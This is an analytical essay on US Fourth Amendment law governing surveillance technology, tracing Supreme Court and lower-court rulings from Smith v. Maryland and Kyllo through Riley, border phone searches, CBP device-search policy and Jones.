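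A telephone company carries calls and also receives information from the caller. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robbery victim began to get threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Without a warrant, police asked the phone company to install a pen register, which records the numbers dialed, on a suspect's line. The device recorded a call from the suspect's home to the victim's.

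Smith relied on *Katz*, but the Court distinguished it. The FBI had listened to Katz's words, while a pen register records only the numbers dialed, which callers knowingly give the phone company so that it can connect them. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that people do not really choose to risk disclosure if they can avoid it only by giving up the telephone. This time distinguishing reduced protection, because *Katz* was a protective precedent.

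### Beepers on the road and in the house

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform. A suspected drug maker's associate collected the drum, and the officers followed the signal from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. *The Two Tests of Search Law* notes that the cabin's owner challenged the tracking but not the installation of the beeper. The Court held that the tracking was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route to anyone who cares to look. The officers had lost sight of the car and found the signal again about an hour later with help from a helicopter, but the Court thought it was enough that they could have seen the same things by watching.

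Knotts warned that this reasoning would allow the police to track any citizen around the clock without a judge's knowledge. Justice Rehnquist replied that if such "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be "time enough then to determine whether different constitutional principles may be applicable".

Because the Court expressly left mass tracking out of its ruling in *Knotts*, a later court that refuses to apply the ruling to mass tracking is distinguishing it, in Re's sense, not narrowing it. The Justices have since ruled on phone location data, most recently in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), and lower courts now face the question of mass tracking in cases about license plate readers.

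The Court distinguished *Knotts* the following year in *United States v. Karo* (1984), where agents tracked a beeper in a can of ether that suspects moved in and out of private houses. The Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a house was a search, because it revealed that the can was there, which the agents could not have learned by watching from the street. The officers in *Knotts* had not used their beeper to learn anything about the inside of the cabin. The boundary of the house therefore mattered again, 17 years after *Katz*, although a device no longer had to pass through the wall from the outside. The prosecution could still use the evidence at issue, because the agents' warrant application contained enough other information to support the warrant.

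### Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment

Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that these rulings have a common logic, though they can look arbitrary. He begins with an imaginary "Year Zero", when nobody has tools for committing crimes or investigating them. Police may watch people in public, but they ordinarily need a warrant to search a home. In Kerr's account, when new tools help criminals or the police, judges loosen or tighten the rules to restore the original balance between them. Kerr thinks this explains why police need a warrant to search a house but not a car, which criminals can use to move and hide evidence.

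The telephone helped both criminals and police. Conspirators no longer had to travel to meet, so an officer on the street could not see who was talking to whom, but wiretaps let police hear conversations inside a house without entering it. On Kerr's theory, *Katz* and *Smith* are consistent. *Katz* protected the words of a call, and *Smith* left dialed numbers unprotected, which gave police back roughly what they used to learn by watching people travel. *Knotts* and *Karo* also fit the theory, since a beeper on the road replaces an officer tailing a car and a beeper in a house replaces an officer going inside.

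The theory fits the 39 years between *Olmstead* and *Katz* less well. Wiretapping plainly increased police power, but the Court declined to tighten the rule in 1928 and again in 1942, and in 1961 it ruled against the police only because their spike microphone had physically entered the premises. Brandeis reasoned much as Kerr would predict, but he did so in dissent.

Kerr could reply that the telephone had also made Olmstead's business possible, so the Justices may not have thought that the police had gained an advantage. He could add that Congress had done some of the adjusting with section 605, and that he claims only that judges try to restore the balance, not that they succeed. But Taft did not try to restore it, and said that the courts could not adopt such a policy by enlarging the amendment's meaning. Section 605 is also a weak defense after *Goldman*, where the Court found that the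 statute did not apply and still did not change its reading of the Constitution. Kerr's theory describes where the law ended up much better than how it got there, and without a time limit, almost any later correction would count in its favor.

Critics also doubt that the theory can guide judges. Kerr presents it partly as a way to make the *Katz* test more definite, since skeptics say that Justices who consult society's expectations are really "looking in a mirror". But judges may also choose a baseline that reflects their own views. If Black's history is right, the Constitution did not restrict eavesdropping in Year Zero, and restoring that balance would favor the government in *Katz*. A judge who starts from the privacy of a closed room would reach the opposite result. This gives some support to the complaint in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* that Kerr's method can justify virtually any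 outcome.

Kerr also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled before ruling on it, because early rules are likely to be mistaken. The Court was hardly early by that standard in 1928, when the telephone was, by Taft's count, fifty years old. Waiting to rule also differs from ruling for the government and then waiting to reconsider, because *Olmstead* gave lower courts a binding precedent, which they were still following when Katz made his calls from the phone booth.

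## Kyllo v. United States and later sensors, from 2001

Kerr argues that courts should wait for a technology to settle before ruling on it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five U.S. Supreme Court Justices did roughly the opposite. The device in the case was a crude heat sensor, but they wrote a rule meant to cover much better sensors still in development.

At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana pointed a thermal imager at his home in Florence, Oregon, from a vehicle across the street. The imager detects infrared radiation and displays warmer surfaces as lighter. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much warmer than the neighboring homes, which suggested the high-intensity lamps that indoor growers use. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants'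 tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

The government argued that the imager had only measured heat on the outside of the house and had revealed nothing intimate. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected both points. He reasoned that a powerful microphone aimed at a house also picks up only sound that has already left it, and the Court had refused to excuse the FBI on that ground in *Katz*. He also wrote that in the home "all details are intimate details", even the can of ether in *Karo*. Moreover, an officer cannot know before a scan what it will reveal. Scalia said the imager in this case might disclose when "the lady of the house takes her daily sauna and bath".

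### The rule and its limits

Scalia's rule has four parts, which Justice Stevens numbered in his dissent. Police conduct a search when:

1. they use "sense-enhancing technology"
2. to obtain "any information regarding the interior of the home"
3. that they could not otherwise have obtained without physically entering a protected area,
4. "at least where" the technology "is not in general public use".

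Without a warrant, courts presume that such a search is unreasonable.

Scalia admitted that the imager was crude, but thought the rule had to account for "more sophisticated systems that are already in use or in development". He cited a Justice Department website that listed a radar system for seeing through walls, a handheld ultrasound device and a "radar flashlight" for detecting people inside buildings. If the Court had approved the imager because it revealed so little, judges would have had to decide how much each later device was allowed to reveal.

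Stevens, writing for the four dissenting Justices, saw no need for a new rule. He argued that the agents had measured heat anyone could notice, for example by seeing snow melt faster on one part of a roof, and had drawn an inference from it. He would have reserved the warrant requirement for equipment that in effect puts its user inside the house, such as a device that gives direct access through the wall. Scalia replied that even the most advanced thermal imagers measure heat from outside, so Stevens's test would never require a warrant for them.

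A later court can find any part of the rule missing. A dog is not obviously technology. Cars, yards and factories are not the interior of a home, and Scalia himself used that difference to distinguish a 1986 ruling that let the government photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air. The third condition fails if officers could have seen the same thing from a public place, and the fourth fails if the device has come into general public use, as any device may.

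The U.S. Supreme Court has since loosened one of these limits. Scalia had written, about the home, that protection does not depend on the "quality or quantity of information" obtained. In *Chatrie* (2026), the Court quoted that remark and used it to reject an exception for short periods of phone location data.

### Drug dogs and the first exception

The Court first refused to apply *Kyllo* in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). During a traffic stop, a police dog sniffed the outside of a car and detected drugs. The driver was convicted, but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for him because the police had no specific facts suggesting drugs before they used the dog. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search because it could reveal only contraband, which nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding.

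Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion this time, distinguished *Kyllo* on the ground that the imager could detect lawful activity. He called this "critical" to the earlier decision and cited the sauna and bath. His reason was broader than saying that a car is not a home, which the Court could have done instead.

This reading is doubtful. Scalia had offered the bath as an example of what a crude device might reveal, and his rule covered "any information" about the interior. Stevens had read the rule that way too, and complained in his 2001 dissent that it would forbid even a mechanical substitute for a drug dog that identified nothing except illegal activity. Four years later he wrote the exception himself, and Scalia joined him. Reason's *Antonin Scalia* describes this as backing off from *Kyllo*. In Re's terms, the result only distinguished *Kyllo*, whose best reading does not reach cars.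 But the stated reason narrowed *Kyllo*, because it would also apply to a drug detector aimed at a house.

### Smart meters: a search, but a reasonable one

Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electric utility. It replaced analog meters, which utilities typically read once a month, with digital smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. A group of them sued, alleging that the data reveal when people are home, when they sleep and which appliances they use. A refrigerator and a grow light draw power in different patterns, so an analyst can identify appliances by comparing a household's readings with a library of known patterns.

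In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, took these allegations as true and held that collecting the data was a search. It followed *Kyllo* closely, reasoning that the readings were at least as revealing as the heat scan and could support the same inference about grow lights with more confidence. The city invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that residents had voluntarily bought its electricity. The court answered that there was no third party, because the city itself collected the data, and that people who need electricity have no real choice about sharing that data.

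The residents still lost, because the court held that the search was reasonable without a warrant. Utility employees collected the data for purposes unrelated to prosecution, and the city's policy barred the utility from giving customer data to the police without a warrant or court order. The court weighed this reduced intrusion against the benefits of faster repairs after power cuts, lower costs and a more stable grid. It warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get, which a city could do by amending its own policy.

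The ruling's protection may also be temporary. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes Is a 'Search'*, noted that the court treated the collection as a search "at least until" smart meters come into general public use. The court said that the meters were "not yet so pervasive", although it knew that some utilities were forcing customers to accept them. If compulsory installation counts as general public use, governments can help end the protection by installing more meters.

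### Cases that courts decided on other grounds

In several cases where *Kyllo* seemed relevant, the court decided on other grounds. One was about whether the exception for drug dogs extends to houses. In 2006 a Miami-Dade detective received an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. A month later officers brought a drug dog to his front porch. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), Scalia held for five Justices that this was a search because the officers had physically intruded on Jardines's property to gather evidence. The majority therefore did not decide whether the officers had also violated his expectation of privacy.

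Justice Kagan, joined by two others, would have relied on privacy as well. She invoked *Kyllo*'s language about devices "not in general public use", according to *Florida v. Jardines*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Courthouse News reported that Justice Alito, for the four dissenters, thought a reasonable person knows that smells leave a house and does not count on them being too faint for anyone but a dog to detect. Only three Justices voted to apply *Kyllo*, and its author was not one of them. The majority's reasoning depends on where the dog stands, so it would not cover a dog on the public sidewalk or a chemical sensor across the street.

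A later case involved radar, which Scalia had tried to address in advance. Steven Denson had served time for armed robbery and then stopped reporting to his probation officer. Police with an arrest warrant traced him to a house in Wichita, where they used a handheld Doppler radar that could detect "human breathing and movement" inside. Such devices send a radio signal through a wall and measure how a moving body changes its frequency. One model, the RANGE-R, weighs less than a pound and a half, and officers hold it against the wall like a stud finder. After the radar detected someone, the officers went in, arrested Denson and found guns that he could not lawfully possess.

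Judge Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court Justice, wrote in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Denson* (2014) that warrantless use of a radar device that detects people inside a home "poses grave Fourth Amendment questions". He cited *Kyllo* but did not apply it, because the police had enough other evidence that Denson was home. His name was on the utility account, he had reported no recent earnings, he was hiding from the police, and the electric meter was "going crazy" at 8:30 on a weekday morning.

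Denson also argued that the police should not have searched the rest of the house for anyone dangerous, because the radar had suggested only one person was inside. Gorsuch agreed in principle that the government "cannot take the benefit of a questionable radar search" and ignore what it showed. But this argument failed too, because the record did not establish the radar's range or whether it could tell one person from several. The court issued no holding on through-the-wall radar, although *Kyllo*'s wording covers it almost perfectly.

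Michigan's courts came closer to a ruling on drones. Long Lake Township believed that Todd and Heather Maxon were storing more junk cars than a 2008 settlement allowed. Trees and buildings hid most of the property from the street, so the township hired a contractor to photograph it by drone three times in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 a state appeals court held that this was a search and compared the drone to the thermal imager in *Kyllo*. This extended *Kyllo*, because the drone had photographed a yard and not the interior of a house. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) and *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed police to look into yards from a plane at 1,000 feet and a helicopter at 400 feet. The Michigan court distinguished those rulings because drones are smaller, cheaper, stealthier and easier to aim at one property.

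The Michigan Supreme Court vacated that decision. After the appeals court heard the case again, the Supreme Court ruled for the township in *Long Lake Township v. Todd Maxon* (2024). The justices unanimously held that courts may not exclude evidence from a zoning case in which a local government seeks only an order about future conduct. They expressly declined to say whether the drone flights were a search.

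A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, criticizes this as evasion. Homeowners and police still do not know what the law allows, and legislators may wait for the courts before they act. The Maxons also cannot easily get an answer by suing for damages. Courts generally hold officers liable only for violating rights that earlier law has clearly established, so a court that keeps avoiding the question makes it harder for the next plaintiff to raise it.

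The Alaska Supreme Court decided a similar question under the state's constitution in *State of Alaska v. John William McKelvey III* (2024). In 2012, state troopers acting on a tip flew past McKelvey's wooded property near Fairbanks at about 600 feet and photographed his greenhouse through a lens that magnified the view about nine times. The pictures showed buckets of unidentifiable plants, which helped the troopers get a search warrant. The court held that police need a warrant to use aircraft and vision-enhancing equipment to examine the area around a home when the owner has shielded that area from view on the ground. Two of the five justices would have required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of that area, even with the naked eye.

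Alaska's constitution expressly protects privacy, and the court did not decide whether the flight violated the Fourth Amendment, which a lower Alaska court had thought "unlikely". The decision for McKelvey therefore does not bind any court outside the state, but the opinion contains one of the fullest judicial criticisms of *Kyllo*'s fourth condition.

### When does a device come into general public use?

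Scalia took the "general public use" condition from *Ciraolo*, where the Court had reasoned that people cannot expect privacy from passing planes when flying is routine. He did not say how common a device must be. Stevens pointed out that the maker of Kyllo's imager had produced close to a thousand units, that an earlier model had sold in the thousands, and that there were 5,000 to 6,000 units of a rival product. Anyone could rent one from any of half a dozen national companies. Scalia answered only that thermal imaging was not "routine".

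If availability is enough to put a device in general public use, the thermal imager may have met that standard in 2001. It almost certainly does now that consumers can buy thermal cameras that plug into a phone. The Seventh Circuit thought that *Kyllo* suggests a stricter test, under which the public must also routinely use the device. That test leaves open whether any ordinary use counts, such as a homeowner checking the attic for missing insulation, or only use to inspect other people's homes.

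A court could answer this by following Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Florida v. Riley*. She asked whether members of the public regularly flew at the police helicopter's altitude, not just whether they legally could. Similarly, a court would ask whether people regularly point thermal cameras at other people's houses. Under that test, homes could remain protected even if every phone had a thermal camera.

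Drones are a harder case, because people do fly them over land they do not own. The Michigan Supreme Court observed that drone use had "dramatically expanded" and that people's expectations of privacy were changing with it. In the 2021 ruling, the majority thought drones were less common than manned aircraft, while the dissenting judge stressed that the public could readily buy and use them. Neither view settles how to treat a drone that carries a thermal camera. A judge could ask how common drones are, how common thermal cameras are, or how common the combination is, and might get a different answer each time. The Alaska Supreme Court considered flight and zoom lens together, because a lens is a far more powerful way to look into a yard when used from an aircraft.

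There is a good argument for a condition of this kind. Flashlights and binoculars also enhance the senses, and few people would want police to get a warrant before shining a flashlight through an uncurtained window. If any neighbor could see something with ordinary equipment, it is hard to argue that the homeowner reasonably expected it to stay hidden. State courts used similar reasoning before *Kyllo*. In 1988, for example, a South Dakota court allowed police to photograph marijuana plants from the air partly because nobody had shown that their lens was special equipment.

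Stevens called the condition "somewhat perverse", because intrusive equipment threatens privacy more as it becomes easier to get. The Alaska court made the same objection and quoted a 2021 Seventh Circuit opinion, *United States v. Tuggle*, which described a "precarious circularity" in which people adopt a technology, their expectations change, and the Constitution then stops protecting what they used to expect. The condition also conflicts with Scalia's stated aim of preserving the degree of privacy that people had against the government when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Nobody in 1791 could measure the heat of a bathroom from the street, so under that aim the protection should remain even if thermal cameras become common.

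The Court in *Kyllo* used the words "at least where," so it decided the case of an uncommon device and left open whether protection lapses once a device becomes common. In Horty's model, if rarity was part of the Court's reason, that reason is missing once the device is common, and a later court may rule either way. Yet the Seventh Circuit wrote in *Naperville* that under *Kyllo* "even an extremely invasive technology" can escape the warrant requirement if it is in general public use. A court that takes this view needs its own argument for it. The flashlight example is a good reason to exempt flashlights, but a much weaker reason to exempt a cheap radar that can detect a person breathing behind a wall.

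## Riley v. California and phone searches at the border, from 2014

On one reading of *Kyllo*, people lose protection against a police device once the device becomes common. When the Supreme Court considered the phones that people carry themselves, it treated their popularity as a reason for more protection. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Riley v. California* (2014) that a visitor from Mars might mistake phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". The Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. (The case has no connection with *Florida v. Riley*, the helicopter case.)

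### Why the Court did not apply *Robinson*

Police have long been able to search people without a warrant when arresting them. In *Chimel v. California* (1969), the Supreme Court justified these searches on the grounds that an arrested person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), an officer had arrested a man for driving with a revoked license and found 14 capsules of heroin in a crumpled cigarette packet in his coat. The officer did not claim to have feared a weapon, and he was unlikely to find evidence about the license in a cigarette packet. The Court upheld the search anyway, because police do not have to show in each case that either danger was present.

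San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags. They found loaded guns in his car, arrested him and took his smartphone. About two hours later, a detective searched the phone at the station and found photographs that linked Riley to a shooting. Roberts admitted that "a mechanical application of *Robinson*" might well allow the search. But *Robinson* was about physical objects, so he asked whether the two reasons from *Chimel* applied to digital data. Data cannot injure an officer, and once police hold a phone, its owner can no longer delete anything by hand. The government answered that an accomplice might erase the phone remotely, or that the phone might lock and encrypt its contents. Roberts saw little evidence that either problem was common, and noted that police can switch a phone off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals.

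Chief Justice Roberts also thought that searching a phone was far more intrusive than searching a pocket. A phone with 16 gigabytes of storage, a standard size at the time, could hold millions of pages of text.

The Court described its ruling as declining to extend *Robinson*, which in Re's terms would be distinguishing the case, but I think the ruling came closer to narrowing it. *Robinson* had allowed "a full search of the person" and had refused to ask whether the reasons for the rule were present. Roberts answered that *Robinson* stopped courts from asking this about each arrest, but not about a whole category of objects. That limit is sensible, but a reader in 1973 would have had trouble finding it in the *Robinson* opinion.

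Justice Alito agreed with the result but doubted the argument from *Chimel*. He pointed out that courts had let police search arrested people for evidence long before anyone justified the practice by the need to protect officers and prevent the destruction of evidence. If the purpose was simply to find evidence, it applies to phones as well as to pockets, so only privacy can justify requiring a warrant for phones, and Alito thought it did.

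Roberts also rejected several compromises. One would have let police look at anything on a phone that had a paper equivalent, such as photographs, because people used to carry those in their wallets. He objected that courts would then have to decide which files resembled which papers, and that police could search thousands of photographs because a wallet might once have held two. He told police to "get a warrant" before searching an arrested person's phone.

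### Phones seized at arrest

Before *Riley*, almost every federal appeals court to consider the question had allowed these searches, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in which lawyers for George Anibowei, a Texas immigration attorney, asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Three months after the ruling, Law360's *Riley Cellphone Search Rule Is Slowly Sweeping The Nation* (2014) reported that lower courts were already losing patience with warrantless phone searches.

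The core rule has held, but a warrant does not always limit the search much. *The Post-Riley Search Warrant* examined lower-court decisions from the first year after *Riley* and found that some magistrates had authorized police to search everything on a phone, while others had approved searches of apps and data without probable cause. Even if a defendant challenged such a warrant, a court could admit the evidence under the good-faith exception because the police had relied on a judge's order.

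Danielsen explains in *Cell Phone Searches After Riley* that *Riley* left the other exceptions to the warrant requirement in place, such as the one that lets police search a phone immediately in an emergency. Some courts have also refused to apply *Riley* to phones that suspects leave behind. In *State v. Brown* (2018), a burglar had dropped a locked phone at the scene, and after six days a detective guessed the passcode, 1-2-3-4. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the burglar had abandoned the phone by making no effort to recover it, and that *Riley* had not changed the rule on abandoned property. A Florida appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. K.C.* (2016), where a suspect had fled a car and left a locked phone inside, reasoning that someone can give up a phone without giving up what is on it. The Florida court's approach fits *Riley* better, because Roberts had refused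 to treat a phone as just another container.

### The border-search exception

The largest limit on *Riley* is at the border, where officers may search people and their belongings without a warrant. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Ramsey* (1977) that such searches are "reasonable simply by virtue of the fact that they occur at the border". Lower courts require *reasonable suspicion* (specific facts that point to wrongdoing, but less than probable cause) for "nonroutine" searches, such as strip searches. Property gets less protection. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Court let agents take apart a car's fuel tank without suspicion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* notes that the Court left room for a different result if a search were destructive enough.

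None of these cases involved digital data. *Ramsey* came closest, since customs officers had opened incoming letters that they suspected contained drugs. But Anibowei points out in the petition that the Court expressly left open whether officers could also read the letters.

### Do agents need suspicion to copy a phone?

The appeals courts first disagreed about *forensic* searches, in which agents connect a device to other equipment to copy or analyze its contents. In a *manual* search, an officer scrolls through the device by hand.

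The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, ruled on forensic searches a year before *Riley*. In *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), agents had taken a laptop from a man returning from Mexico and sent it to a laboratory about 170 miles away, where an examiner recovered deleted images. The full court required reasonable suspicion for such an examination because a laptop holds years of private material, including files the owner thinks are gone. It ruled against the man because it found that the agents had enough suspicion.

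The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighboring states, relied on *Riley* to reach a similar result in *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018). Agents had found gun parts in a traveler's luggage at Dulles airport and spent a month extracting data from his phone. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2026), the court held that this was a nonroutine search requiring "some measure of individualized suspicion" but did not decide whether agents needed a warrant.

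Two weeks later, the Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Touset*. It held that agents in Florida, Georgia and Alabama need no suspicion, even for a forensic search. The court reasoned that a phone is property, and that the Supreme Court had required suspicion at the border only for intrusive searches of a person's body. It also objected that a suspicion requirement would give special protection to the devices people most often use to store child sexual abuse images.

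Of the three decisions, *Touset* follows the older border cases most closely, but it omits the step that mattered in *Riley*. There, the Court did not think the rule for the cigarette packet in *Robinson* settled how to treat a phone, even though both were property.

### What may agents look for?

Courts also disagree about what border agents may search a phone for. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), agents found about 14 kilograms of cocaine in a spare tire at the Mexican border. They then searched the driver's phone, copied numbers from its call log and photographed messages. The Ninth Circuit held that the border search exception lets agents search a phone for contraband, meaning illegal files, but not for evidence of a crime, even smuggling. Under that rule, the agents could have scrolled through the phone for illegal images but could not write down the phone numbers. The court overturned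 the conviction.

The First Circuit rejected this limit in *Alasaad v. Mayorkas* (2021), a suit by eleven travelers whose devices agents had taken. It held that agents could also search for evidence of border crimes, because such evidence helps them stop those crimes. It did not require a warrant or probable cause for any device search, or any suspicion for a manual one.

The Fourth Circuit took a middle position in *United States v. Aigbekaen* (2019). Agents had copied a man's devices at an airport to investigate sex trafficking inside the United States. The court held that a forensic search without a warrant requires suspicion of an offense connected to the purposes of the border exception, such as protecting national security or blocking contraband. But it admitted the evidence because the agents had relied on earlier law in good faith.

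*Cano* follows *Riley*'s method most closely, since it permits only searches that serve the exception's original purpose. But it is hard to apply, because an officer who may check every picture for illegal images will also see everything else in the pictures. Whether the search was legal then depends on what the officer was looking for.

### The New York rulings and the Second Circuit

Two federal trial judges in New York went further than any appeals court. In *United States v. Smith* (2023), the FBI was investigating Jatiek Smith for a domestic crime. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, border agents copied his whole phone at the investigators' request when he returned from a trip, though they had no reason to expect illegal files on it. Judge Rakoff held that agents generally need a warrant to copy and search an American citizen's phone. In a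 passage that EFF quotes, he reasoned that keeping a phone out of the country does not keep out its data, which probably also exist on servers elsewhere. In *United States v. Sultanov* (2024), Judge Morrison required a warrant for manual searches too, because scrolling through a phone also intrudes deeply on its owner's privacy.

Both judges applied the good-faith exception, so neither defendant kept the phone evidence out of his case. Their rulings also did not bind other judges. Abramowitz and Sack (2026) report in *Border Searches and Electronic Data* that in November 2025 Judge Brown, who sits on the same court as Morrison, disagreed with *Smith* and allowed a search on reasonable suspicion.

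The Second Circuit, the appeals court above all three judges, ruled on September 17, 2026, in *United States v. Alisigwe*. Investigators suspected Chinwendu Alisigwe, a lawful permanent resident, of using false passports to open bank accounts in other people's names. Officers stopped him at New York's JFK airport in 2019 and again in 2021, scrolled through his phone and photographed what they found. Judge Menashi held that they had needed neither a warrant nor suspicion. He wrote that *Riley* did not govern because the border exception "relies on a different rationale" from the rule on searches at arrest. Alisigwe also argued that agents may search only for contraband and evidence of border offenses. Menashi answered that the government controls who enters the country as well as what enters, and that looking for evidence of crime among arriving travelers is part of that control.

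In Horty's model, the court was free to rule this way because the border is a new factor in the government's favor. But a court that relies on the border's different rationale must still ask whether it fits a phone, because *Riley* requires any extension of a physical-search rule to digital data to "rest on its own bottom". Kerr argues in *Second Circuit Rejects Limits on Border Searches of Cell Phones* (2026) that it does not fit, because a person cannot be hidden in a phone and data are not subject to tariffs. People can carry illegal images across the border, but he says that agents actually search phones to catch criminals, and that the exception gives them a windfall.

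Menashi's point about controlling who enters is a partial reply to Kerr. It applies better to Alisigwe than to Smith, because the government cannot refuse entry to a citizen like Smith, whatever is on the phone. Kerr's argument for a warrant is also strongest for citizens. The Second Circuit, however, did not distinguish between citizens and other travelers.

Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, describes the decision as overruling protections that lower courts had established. A later panel may still be able to limit it. The trial judge had found that the officers had reasonable suspicion, so the appeals court could have upheld the conviction without deciding whether they needed any. Judge Lee, the third member of the panel, agreed with the result but not with the conclusion that these searches are routine. A future defendant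 could argue that this conclusion is nonbinding dicta, although the majority plainly meant it as a holding. Smith's appeal was still pending in August 2026, and his lawyers could distinguish *Alisigwe* because officers searched Alisigwe's phone by hand, while agents copied Smith's entire phone.

Two other appeals courts ruled for the government in July 2026. The Seventh Circuit again allowed manual searches without suspicion in *United States v. Eta* (National Law Review, *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant*, 2026). The Fourth Circuit did the same in *United States v. Jose Belmonte Cardozo* (2026), but kept its suspicion requirement for forensic searches. EFF had argued for one standard for both kinds of search (Castillo, *The Fourth Circuit Says Border Agents Can Search Your Phone By Hand*, 2026). EFF has a point, because an officer with a camera and enough time can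 record much of what forensic software would extract. But the software can also recover deleted files and sort through the whole device in minutes.

After *Alisigwe*, seven appeals courts allow warrantless phone searches at the border, and the Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant for some phone searches there. Travelers may also have a free speech argument under the First Amendment. The Second Circuit rejected that argument, but in November 2026 Reason's *Border agents seized and copied an immigration policy critic's phone* reported that a federal judge had seen a First Amendment violation in such a search.

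### The border agency's own rules

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has a policy that is in some places stricter than the courts require. CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2018) divides searches into basic and advanced. In a basic search, an officer looks through the device by hand and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects external equipment to review, copy or analyze the contents. An advanced search requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion or "a national security concern". Connecting equipment only to gain access to the device does not make a search advanced.

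This definition is technology-tied because it depends on the equipment, not on how much the officer learns. Many phones can now search their owner's photographs for a described object or person. An officer who uses that feature by hand is still conducting a basic search under the directive's wording, even though the feature finds things that once required an analyst.

The 2018 directive also bars officers from intentionally using a device to reach information stored only on remote servers. To prevent this, officers have the traveler disconnect the device from networks, for example by switching on airplane mode, or disconnect it themselves. But many apps keep copies of recent messages and pictures on the phone, and officers may look at those. What officers can see therefore depends partly on how an app's developers store its data.

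CBP's new directive, *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the two kinds of search, and cloud data generally remain off limits, according to Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*. BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US* reports that the list of devices now includes smart watches, drones and vehicle infotainment systems. This change matters less than it seems to, because the list only gives examples. CBP defines an electronic device as one that "may contain information in an electronic or digital form", and similar wording in the older directive arguably already covered a smart watch.

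The number of searches has risen steeply. The figures below for 2015 to 2017 come from Crowell & Moring's *Searches of Electronic Devices at the Border Increase Nearly 60 Percent* (2018), and the later ones from CBC's *U.S. customs searched a record number of electronic devices last year*.

| Fiscal year | Devices searched |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,503 |
| 2016 | 19,051 |
| 2017 | 30,200 |
| 2023 | 41,767 |
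| 2024 | 47,047 |
| 2025 | 55,318 |

In 2025, 50,922 of the device searches by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) were basic, and 13,590 involved devices belonging to US citizens, according to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. CBP processed more than 419 million travelers that year, or about 7,600 for every device it searched. Most travelers will never have a phone searched, but an officer does not need a reason to do a basic search.

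Anibowei is challenging these policies. Agents have searched his phone at least five times. The first time, in 2016, they copied everything on it, including confidential messages with clients. He now leaves his work phone at home when he travels. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled against him in November 2025 because two of its 2023 precedents had already rejected a warrant requirement. His lawyers complain that those precedents mostly followed other appeals courts instead of applying *Riley*'s method, and note that *Riley* went against most of the appeals courts. They asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August 2026. The docket shows that the government waived its right to respond in September, and in late October commentators were still urging the Justices to hear the case.

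## Carpenter v. United States in the lower courts, 2018 to 2025

*Riley* protects the data stored on a phone, but phone companies also keep records of where a phone has been. The government could argue that *Miller* and *Smith*, the cases on bank records and dialed numbers, left those location records unprotected. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five Supreme Court Justices decided that police generally need a warrant to get them. The Justices called their decision narrow, and lower courts have had to work out how narrow it is.

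### From *Jones* to *Carpenter*

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and investigators suspected him of dealing cocaine. In 2005 they attached a GPS tracker to his wife's Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days. Their warrant had expired the day before they attached the tracker, and it did not cover Maryland, where they installed the device.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the government relied on *Knotts*, the case about following a beeper on public roads. The D.C. Circuit distinguished it because the Supreme Court had left open the question of round-the-clock tracking. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a month of someone's travel reveals much more than the separate trips do. Visiting a bar every evening, for example, shows a habit that a single visit does not. Under this reasoning, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, police actions that are not searches individually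 can add up to a search.

All nine Justices ruled for Jones in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia wrote for five of them that the police had conducted a search by physically intruding on a vehicle to gather information. He distinguished *Knotts* because nobody in that case had challenged the installation of the beeper. Justice Alito, writing for the other four, relied on privacy instead. He thought people do not expect the police to record every movement of a car for "a very long period". Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking.

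Five Justices believed that a month of GPS tracking invades privacy, but the Court's holding was about the physical intrusion. No binding decision therefore barred police from following someone without touching a car.

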